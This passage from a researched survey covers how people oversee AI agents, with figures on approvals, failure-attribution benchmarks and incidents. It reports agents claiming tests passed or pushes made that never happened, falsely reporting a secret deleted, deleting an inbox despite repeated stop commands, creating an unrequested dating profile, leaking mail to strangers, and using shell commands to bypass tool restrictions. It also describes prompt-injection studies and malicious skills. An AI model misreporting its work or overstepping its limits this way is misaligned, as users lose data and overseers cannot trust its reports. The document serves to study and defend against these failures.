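LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log. If an agent plans to read, write and execute, but the log contains read, read and write, the two share a sequence of length two and the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.36 across sessions, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps.

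This measure is coarse and may undercount departures from the plan. An agent that plans to run the tests but runs a text search instead can appear to have followed its plan, because both count as "execute". Departures aren't necessarily a bad sign, since an agent should change its plan when the code differs from what it expected. In sessions with high divergence, developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code later.

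Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also argue that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent abandons it. They score each report by how much of it matches the plan minus how much matches the log. The score was positive, meaning the report was closer to the plan, in 38.7% of sessions, and it rose as agents diverged further from the plan. But the formula produces some of that rise. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the score can't be positive. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that agents report what they planned instead of what they did.

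The individual false claims are more convincing:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
| --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | Text searches of the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and a status check, but no push |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected an automated build, but none that created a pull request |

Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how common unsupported claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but on a sample of 99 it agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time. The model's errors usually favoured the agent. The researchers reported the failed check and drew no conclusions from the model's figure.

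### Why reviewers need the recorded arguments

In the invented newsletter example, the agent told its user that it had archived 48 newsletters, but three of them were electricity bills. If it had mistaken the bills for newsletters, its report would repeat the mistake, and reading the report more carefully wouldn't help. The arguments of the archive call are better evidence because the framework copied them directly from the call. They are the 48 identifiers that the archive tool received, and a user who sees them next to the subject lines can pick out the bills. Similarly, anyone who sees that the agent ran only text searches will know that it had no basis for reporting "All tests pass".

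A tool call's arguments show what the agent asked the tool to do, which may differ from what happened. In the pizza example, the customer needed to look at the cart to find out. A reviewer should therefore see the result too and, for important actions, check the mailbox, cart or account directly.

Showing all 59 actions in full would produce the kind of wordy trace that Magentic-UI's users struggled with. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. For example, "All tests pass" would link to the test program's output.

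This wouldn't reveal a harmful action that the agent's report never mentioned. Always showing hard-to-reverse commands in full, whether or not the agent mentions them, could fix that. The list would usually be short, because only 0.3% of the logged actions matched the researchers' patterns for such commands, which included recursive deletions and forced pushes. Both displays need a trace that includes tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

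### Models that look for the decisive step

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The model usually has to identify the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieves a correct table. At step 16, another compares the rankings and overlooks the film *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. The decisive step is 16, because the agent had the right data and misread it.

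Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task of identifying which agent and step caused a failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results at the time were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. The three original methods read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it. When Deng and colleagues reran them with 2026 models, the methods found the exact step in 15% to 38% of runs.

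Newer methods give the model more structure to work with. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, describe a Microsoft system that works like this:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. It writes checks based on the tools' definitions, any written policy, and the steps so far. If an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, for example, a check recounts them in the tool's output.
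3. It runs the checks at each step and lists every violation with its evidence.
4. A model reads the run and the list, and picks the first step whose violations explain the failure.

DeFA maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On Who&When, it found the exact faulty step in up to 52.7% of runs and the responsible agent in up to 72.3%, depending on the model. AgentRx found the step in 36% to 40%.

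Other benchmarks give very different numbers. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects failed runs that average 156 steps. *Who&When Pro* instead replays a successful run up to some point and then inserts an error, so the error's exact location is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both planted and natural failures to test a small statistical model that ranks steps by the words and word fragments in them.

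| Benchmark | Failed runs | Typical length | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | 184, natural | 22 steps | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| AgentRx | 170, natural | 3 to 36 steps, depending on the source | 36% to 83% (Barke and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural | 27 steps | 27.1% (Duan and colleagues) |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural | 156 steps | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |
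| Who&When Pro, text runs | 6,257, planted | 6 steps | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues) |

The same small model scored 91% on planted errors and 27% on natural ones. The gap may be due to recognisable wording in the planted errors, but those runs were also much shorter, and the model had far more of them to learn from. Whatever the reason, operators shouldn't expect the higher figure on their own agents' failures. Length seems to matter for natural failures too, since *SIRCA* (2026) reports lower accuracy on the longer runs in Who&When for every method it compares.

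An approximate answer may be enough for someone who will read the surrounding steps anyway. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the correct step in about 70% of runs. Giving a model the whole log did nearly as well, at 61% to 73%. On LongRCA Bench, though, the best method came within five steps only 37% of the time.

When these tools err, they tend to identify a symptom instead of the cause. In one of Barke and colleagues' cases, an agent planned its next steps around a PDF that it had not actually downloaded. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked a request much later, at step 51. But a cheaper version of AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run, while human annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes, so it makes sense as a first pass.

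Human readers also disagree about which step is at fault. When two annotators for LongRCA Bench read the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the differences, but a method that misses the official answer may sometimes have picked another defensible one.

### Knowing what should have happened

All of these tools start with a run that somebody knows has failed. When a defect is silent, nobody has a reason to use them until someone reading the trace notices that something is wrong. To notice this, the reader needs an idea of what should have happened.

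A trace often doesn't contain everything a reader needs to judge whether the agent made a mistake. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Residents could get a different price by ticking a box on the website. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Since a trace lists only the boxes the agent ticked, readers have to think of the missed box on their own. Sometimes only the user can decide whether a result is wrong. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

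Fuller records make faults easier to locate. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that accuracy in the TraceElephant experiments improved by up to 76.5% when the records included the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs. An operator who leaves message content out of traces loses much of this benefit.

Writing down the requirements before the run may help just as much. A person or a model can then check the trace against a requirement such as "use resident prices" without relying on the agent's later account. AgentRx offers some support for this. Its checks raised accuracy most, from 29.9% to 42.7%, on a set of retail tasks that came with a written policy. On two sets without a policy, accuracy rose by only two to four percentage points, although those runs differed in other ways too.

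## What records of ordinary use show

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. No comparable figures appear to exist for OpenClaw or any other self-hosted agent. The available evidence about those agents comes from internet scans, public repositories and users' own accounts.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

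Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. In the paper, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% | About 9% |

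The auto-approval figure for experienced users is for people with about 750 sessions. The comparison includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so these people had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. People who dislike approving actions may also be more likely to keep using the product once they find the auto-approval setting. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't show how much any one person changed.

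Anthropic released more figures in August 2026, when it made automated review the default:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can.

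It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own reviewer, so it had a reason to pick figures that make prompts look ineffective. Still, counts from logs are better evidence of what people do than what they remember doing.

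A high approval rate is reasonable if nearly all the commands are harmless. The contrast with plans shows that the same users push back when they have an opinion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, by a model's count. A dangerous command is usually part of how the agent does the job, which people mostly leave to it. And someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a risk.

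### Habit or a different kind of supervision

One explanation for these figures is that people stop reading prompts after hundreds of harmless ones, and then write a broad rule or turn the prompts off. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

Anthropic prefers another explanation for its February figures, which is that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. A new user who reviews every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent during a turn.

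This explains why interruptions would rise, but it also means that the rise may not reflect closer attention, since some interruptions may just replace refusals. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the figures less favourably and wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

A simple calculation gives some support to Anthropic's explanation. Suppose experience changes only how many people use auto-approval, and people interrupt at one fixed rate with it and another without it. To get from 5% to 9% overall as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, the two rates would have to be 21% and 1%:

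- New users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more often within at least one of the two modes. (The calculation assumes that sessions in both modes have about the same number of turns.) But they may do so because they attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote, and adds that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

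The reasons for interrupting are mostly about getting the work done. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other listed reasons, such as wanting to do the next step personally, account for 5% to 7% each. None is specifically about a dangerous action, although "doing too much" may include some overreach. The list covers only 68% of interruptions, and Claude itself sorted them by reason.

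Anthropic could separate the two explanations with data it may already have:

- **Interruption rates by mode.** These would show whether experienced users interrupt more often than new users who also have auto-approval on, for tasks of similar difficulty.
- **Time spent on each prompt.** If habit is the explanation, experienced users should approve a risky command about as quickly as a harmless one. People who are still supervising should slow down.
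- **Timing of interruptions.** Stopping an agent after it has deleted the files is much less useful than stopping it before.
- **The same people over time.** Following individuals would show whether their behaviour changed or whether the cautious users left.

### What practitioners say about their decisions

People's own accounts suggest that both explanations are partly right. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and based a survey on the findings. Another 115 practitioners completed the survey, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

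| Attitude to a request | Most common reasons or examples |
| --- | --- |
| More likely to grant | Read-only access (98.1%), an isolated environment (82.2%), clearly limited scope (81.3%) |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files (69.2%), an action that doesn't fit the task (67.3%) |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), administrator access (56.1%) |

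The same action can therefore be acceptable in one setting and not in another. One interviewee described an agent that had permission to use a whole workspace and, when asked to change one project, changed others too. The agent went beyond the request without exceeding its permissions, so a permission rule that covers only folders would not catch this.

When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during a run, which is the behaviour Anthropic describes, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could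 choose several answers, and many apparently switch between these approaches. Most watch more closely when the work is important or risky. One interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may be tired or in a hurry, and a system that learned from those clicks would turn the person's least careful decisions into a standing rule. Their conclusion also applies to open frameworks that might predict permissions from past approvals.

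A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, so that a user could broaden "don't read this password file" to "don't do anything that needs my password".

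Among the respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. But 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. A longer record alone probably wouldn't help these readers much.

The practitioners were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong opinions about agents are probably overrepresented. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents may also overestimate how careful they are. The 70.1% who said they pay close attention to permissions are hard to reconcile with Claude Code's logs, although the logs cover a different group of users.

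### Reports of agents damaging files

Usage logs show what people approve, but not the harm that can follow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies that harm using 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent without approvals.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

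The reports cover 13 agents. Claude Code has the most reports, with 97, but that count is weak evidence about its safety because it has many users. Codex and Gemini, whose command-line agents have open code, together account for 93 reports.

In 158 reports, the harm had happened. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating its effect. Of the incidents and attacks, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Among cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

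User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports:

- In 80, the user had set the agent to run without approval.
- In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file.

These numbers add up to more than 105 because some reports belong to both groups. Failures of the agent's own safeguards contributed to 218 reports, and mistakes by the model to 168. In 77 cases the agent used the command line to get around a restriction on its built-in tools, for example by printing a file that its file-reading tool couldn't open. Better permission prompts would not have prevented those cases, because the user never had a chance to refuse.

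The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed. These two figures can't show whether bypassing checks adds risk, because the reports cover many products over two years and some describe flaws that nobody had yet triggered in real use. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions with and without approvals ended badly, including unreported cases.

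Public reports also overrepresent obvious damage. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. People can't report damage they haven't noticed, so a file that an agent quietly corrupted is less likely to be reported than an erased drive. GitHub issues also come mostly from people with technical knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues argue that users should review the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their prototype, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. During the run, it asks the user only about sensitive access. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Users review one set of changes at the end of a run instead of hundreds of prompts during it. YoloFS can't reverse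 a leaked password or anything that happens outside the file system.

### What hundreds of thousands of public logs reveal

The largest public collection of agent logs comes from GitHub's cloud agents. A developer assigns an agent a task, and it works in a fresh sandbox on GitHub's computers until it opens or updates a pull request, a proposed change that people can accept or reject. Each session's log is public if the repository is public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions downloaded from 40,565 repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026.

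A log contains the developer's prompt, the model's reasoning text, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens used. The dataset contains 28.5 million tool calls. Researchers can use the logs to see whether an agent that reported passing tests had run them, or what it did after a test failed. The dataset includes both successful and failed sessions, so researchers can also compare them.

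Earlier collections lack either detail or breadth. SWE-chat has full logs from 707 repositories, but only from developers who installed a logging tool and chose to save the results, so successful work is probably overrepresented. TraceLab removed the prompts, tool inputs and outputs before publication. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations but released only totals.

AgentLogs gives some idea of how people follow up on an agent's work. About 42% of sessions began when someone mentioned Copilot in a pull request comment or review. In most of these cases, that person had presumably looked at the pull request and wanted a change. But the agents don't ask for permission before each command, so the logs can't show whether people read approval prompts. Of the sessions with a recorded agent, 98.8% used GitHub's own Copilot agent. The data covers only public repositories with at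 least ten stars, and just 2.18% of those had used the platform.

Nobody had to opt in, which makes the sample less selective but exposes more people. Richards and colleagues kept usernames and removed names, email addresses and biographies from the user records. They don't describe a similar clean-up of the logs, where a tool result can include anything the agent read, such as an error message containing a password. The logs were already public, but the dataset lets anyone download and search them all together instead of opening them one at a time. If a developer later deletes a repository, its logs will remain in existing copies of the dataset.

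### Why there is so little data on open frameworks

OpenClaw's settings and transcripts stay on the operator's computer, so neither the project nor outside researchers can count how many operators have turned on approvals or a sandbox. They can study only what people make public, on purpose or by accident.

The largest set of these records comes from Reddit. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person posts about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. Cost and reliability were much more common topics than oversight. Only about 3% of posts were mainly about seeing what the agent had done, and slightly fewer were mainly about approvals or other points where the user steps in.

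Users described getting what they wanted in 67.7% of the posts about approvals and intervention, but in only 29.4% of the 1,914 posts that described the effort of supervising the agent. They were happier setting limits beforehand, such as "nothing sends without a human", and checking the results afterwards. They disliked answering questions during a run. One user kept getting permission prompts for things they had already requested. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where "the approval dialogs never actually appear", and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step.

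Since OpenClaw didn't ask for approval by default in April, these users may have changed the settings, used an earlier version, or seen prompts from the operating system. Reddit posts seldom give enough detail to tell which. People also tend to post when something goes especially well or badly, and one enthusiastic user can write dozens of posts. These percentages therefore describe what people discuss, not how most installations work.

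Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and found 162 with concrete security concerns about OpenClaw. They added 180 issues from the project's GitHub page, but did not test whether the reported weaknesses were real. Reddit commenters made 543 suggestions for reducing the risks, including monitoring the agent and requiring human approval. These suggestions show what users advise each other to do, but not how many follow the advice.

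Internet scans count actual installations, but only badly protected ones. OpenClaw's central process should normally accept connections only from its own machine or through a protected route. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 publicly reachable installations on 31 January. SecurityScorecard, another security company, then found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported more than 135,000 on 12 February, far more than other counts published that day. New installations can't explain such a sudden jump, so much of it probably reflects how and when the company scanned. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 in late March.

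Nobody knows what share of all installations these are. OpenClaw had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August, but people can star a project without installing it. An installation may also require approval for commands or run them all without it, whether or not scanners can reach it. The scans do show that many operators, by mistake or by choice, run OpenClaw in a way its designers didn't intend. Something similar seems true of the services that agents connect to. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live servers on the public internet, and 40.55% of them offered their tools without checking who was connecting.

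Some developers publish their agents' configuration files with their code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using the settings in these files to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with those that supervise them closely. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 files from public repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared any limits on the agent's permissions. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the program that searched the files was unreliable and correctly identified just 31 cases. The true share of projects with limits is probably higher, since many of the files contain instructions for the model and users may keep their permission rules elsewhere.

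Model providers are another possible source. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to run their own agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, although Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement. Some of these agents were probably built on open frameworks. But Anthropic has no reliable way to group the calls into sessions and can see little of the software around the model, so it couldn't report on OpenClaw or LangGraph separately.

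Open-source projects could collect better data without collecting anyone's transcripts. OpenClaw, for example, could invite operators to send an anonymous summary of whether approvals and sandboxing are on, how often approval prompts appear and how often people refuse them. Volunteers would still differ from other operators, but the sample would include installations that scanners can't reach and that nobody has complained about.

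## Tests and incidents in unfamiliar environments

Agents that behave well in one setting often fail in another. In an October 2026 test, four models each attempted a set of ordinary office tasks five times. The safest model did something harmful in at least one attempt on 27% of the tasks, and the least safe did so on 91%. That same year, an agent that had handled a small test inbox deleted mail from a full one, and models broke into real companies while describing the companies as part of an exercise.

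### What changes in a new environment

A rule such as "ask before deleting" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Besides running the permission experiment, Yan built a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and uses a Claude model to label each new tool by its likely effects, based on the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. On 100 tools the model hadn't seen before, its action labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 69%, and its main action matched for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so everyday tools may be easier to label.

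The annotators read the same descriptions as the model and didn't run the tools. No central authority checks that an MCP tool does only what its description says. If a currency converter also uploaded the user's contacts and its description left this out, both the model and the annotators would label it harmless.

Permissions also rarely specify who owns information or who may receive it. An operator can allow an agent to read email, but a mailbox contains other people's private information, and strangers who can message the agent may ask for it.

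An agent's only information about its surroundings comes from its instructions and tool results. If the instructions describe a live system as a test, any assessment the model makes of whether an action could hurt someone starts from a false premise.

### Ordinary requests in simulated workplaces

In an earlier study, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with real browsers, command lines and messaging tools. Depending on the model, the agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks that offered an opportunity to do so. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

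*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four newer models 110 requests in nine simulated workplaces, including a recruiting team, a logistics firm and a customer support centre. Each workplace had hundreds of documents, messages and records. All the models ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent. None of the requests was malicious. In one, a manager wants a 45-minute meeting to put an employee on a formal improvement plan. The agent should book the room without giving the reason on the calendar, which the whole company can read.

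Each model tried each task five times. The table shows the share of tasks on which all five attempts were safe. An attempt also counted as safe if the agent stopped to ask the user before doing any harm.

| Model | All 110 tasks | Request conflicts with a safety boundary (19) | Files, no conflict (28) | Communication, no conflict (61) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 57.9% | 96.4% | 65.6% |
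| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | 36.8% | 60.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 10.5% | 39.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 4.9% |

These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday work, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually acted unsafely. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the attempts, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers in 90% of a sample. If it wrongly marked 5% of safe attempts as unsafe, at random, a perfectly safe agent would fail about 23% of the tasks. Judging errors probably don't explain most of the failures, though, because the researchers examined one unsafe attempt for each of GPT-6 Astra's 30 failed tasks and identified a reason every time.

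When the request didn't conflict with a safety boundary, all four models did worse with messages than with files. This matters for open frameworks because their controls tend to be less detailed for messages and calendar entries than for commands and files.

In half of its failed tasks, GPT-6 Astra read the relevant restriction and then broke it. In six other failed tasks, it treated approval for one action as approval for something else. Failing to find the evidence wasn't a common cause of failure for any of the models. A complete trace would therefore usually contain the restriction, and a reviewer who saw the tool results could catch the mistake. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so it would have to judge the calendar entry without knowing what the agent had read.

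Over five runs of each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks but all five times on only 9.1%. An operator who watches an agent do a job well once therefore learns little about what it will do unattended.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports that leading models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user asked. They did so in 26.8% to 40.0% of these cases, compared with 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where a safe way existed. When there is no safe way, the agent can only act safely by stopping or doing something other than what the user requested.

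Testing a model in conversation may not reveal unsafe behavior that appears when it acts as an agent. In *SayDo* (2026), six models chose unsafe actions 14% of the time when asked what an imagined robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe actions rose from 2% to 80%, while the closed models showed no measurable change. The test had only 11 tasks, and controlling a robot arm is very different from managing a mailbox. Still, people who run their own agents often choose open-weight models, and they should be wary of safety scores from chat tests.

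### Hidden instructions in five professions

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with prompt injections in 120 cases. The cases were set in realistic workspaces for software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and DevOps (running a company's software and servers). Each case hid an attack in a skill file, an email or a web page, and the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before reaching it.

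The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Newer models have replaced all five, so the totals are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between attacks may last longer. Averaged over the five models on OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in skill files, 60.5% in email and 43.0% in web pages. Attacks in DevOps succeeded nearly twice as often as those in law. Wei and colleagues suggest that legal privilege made the models more careful, whereas people dealing with a server failure are expected to share technical details quickly.

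Some of the smaller experiments suggest that an agent becomes easier to deceive as its surroundings become familiar:

- In eight finance cases, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% in 64-turn ones.
- When emails came from named colleagues who also appeared in the workspace, Sonnet leaked all 40 planted secrets. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19.
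- Sonnet ran a malicious script that had replaced an existing file, but read and refused a similar script that arrived as a new file.

The wording of an attack also affected whether it worked. Sonnet rejected a web page's instruction to update a database. When a similar page contained only a false claim that a value didn't match, Sonnet copied the claim into a report for a vice-president. This comparison involved just three cases, but it suggests that monitors searching for commands hidden in web pages could miss such attacks, since a false statement contains no command.

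Wei and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6 on NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with enforced limits on files and network access. Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% on ordinary OpenClaw. A difference this small could be chance, but the extra limits didn't stop many of the attacks. One likely reason is that many attacks needed only permitted actions, such as putting a secret into an email draft, which doesn't yet cross any network boundary.

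### Agents that take requests from strangers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, and people could reach the agents through Discord and email. The researchers went against OpenClaw's security advice by giving the agents unrestricted command-line access and letting strangers talk to them. They looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures happen.

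The agents did most of what strangers asked unless a request looked obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time, and another person's agent sent a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but then sent the whole email with the number in it. The chat logs recorded both leaks, but no rule in the code kept the agents from sending their owners' mail to other people. Such a rule would have stopped both, however harmless the requests sounded.

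In another case, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for other methods and offered to reset its email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, and the researcher confirmed twice. The agent then erased its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the agent's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

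The agent asked a stranger, rather than its owner, for approval before acting. An approval request protects the owner only if the software sends it to the owner and ignores answers from anyone else. OpenClaw's lists of approvers can do this for commands, but a model bypasses them when it asks for confirmation in an ordinary chat message. The false report would also have misled anyone who read only the agent's messages, because the evidence that it was false was in the mailbox.

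In another case, an agent asked to keep checking a file started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. A cap on the agent's steps wouldn't have stopped the scripts, because they kept running outside the agent loop. The operator would have needed a time limit on the processes themselves.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw on a Mac mini to archive old email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted messages, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

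Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and produced so much text that OpenClaw had to shorten the conversation, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. No code enforced that instruction, so nothing else stopped the agent from acting.

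Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the messages that followed. The agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. The February release that made "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" work as stop commands was probably a response to this incident.

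Yue had a good record of the agent's plan, because the agent described it in the chat as it worked. But she had no limit set outside the conversation and no stop command that worked from her phone. The agent only needed to read the mail to make suggestions, so read-only access would have prevented every deletion without making the job harder. An approval step in the delete tool's code would also have worked, because compaction can't remove it.

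The trial run could have revealed the problem only if the test inbox was large enough to cause compaction. A copy of the full inbox would have been a better test.

### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and let it connect to websites for AI agents, such as the social network Moltbook. According to news reports from February 2026, he later discovered that the agent had created a profile for him on the dating site MoltMatch and was screening possible matches. Luo hadn't told it to do this, and said the profile didn't represent him authentically.

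What went wrong here is less clear than in Yue's case, because Luo had given the agent broad permission to explore, and joining a new website could count as exploring. Permission to visit websites doesn't normally distinguish between reading a page and publishing a profile under someone's name.

OpenClaw saves transcripts by default, so a record of the sign-up probably existed, but Luo would have had to look for it. Requiring approval for new accounts and public posts would have let him refuse beforehand. This would interrupt most users only occasionally, and in Yan's experiment most people who were asked about each action refused a public post.

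The site could also have asked the person in each profile to confirm it. This would have protected people who don't run an agent, such as the Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on the site.

### Skills that send data out

A skill can contain code as well as instructions, and OpenClaw users can install skills written by strangers. In January 2026, security researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge and used prompt injection. They also found that the repository's vetting was too weak to keep malicious skills out.

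*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) collects similar findings from other security companies. Trend Micro reported skills that decoded hidden commands during installation and used them to install AMOS, malware that steals passwords and other data from Macs. VirusTotal found harmless-looking skills that ran disguised scripts to download malware.

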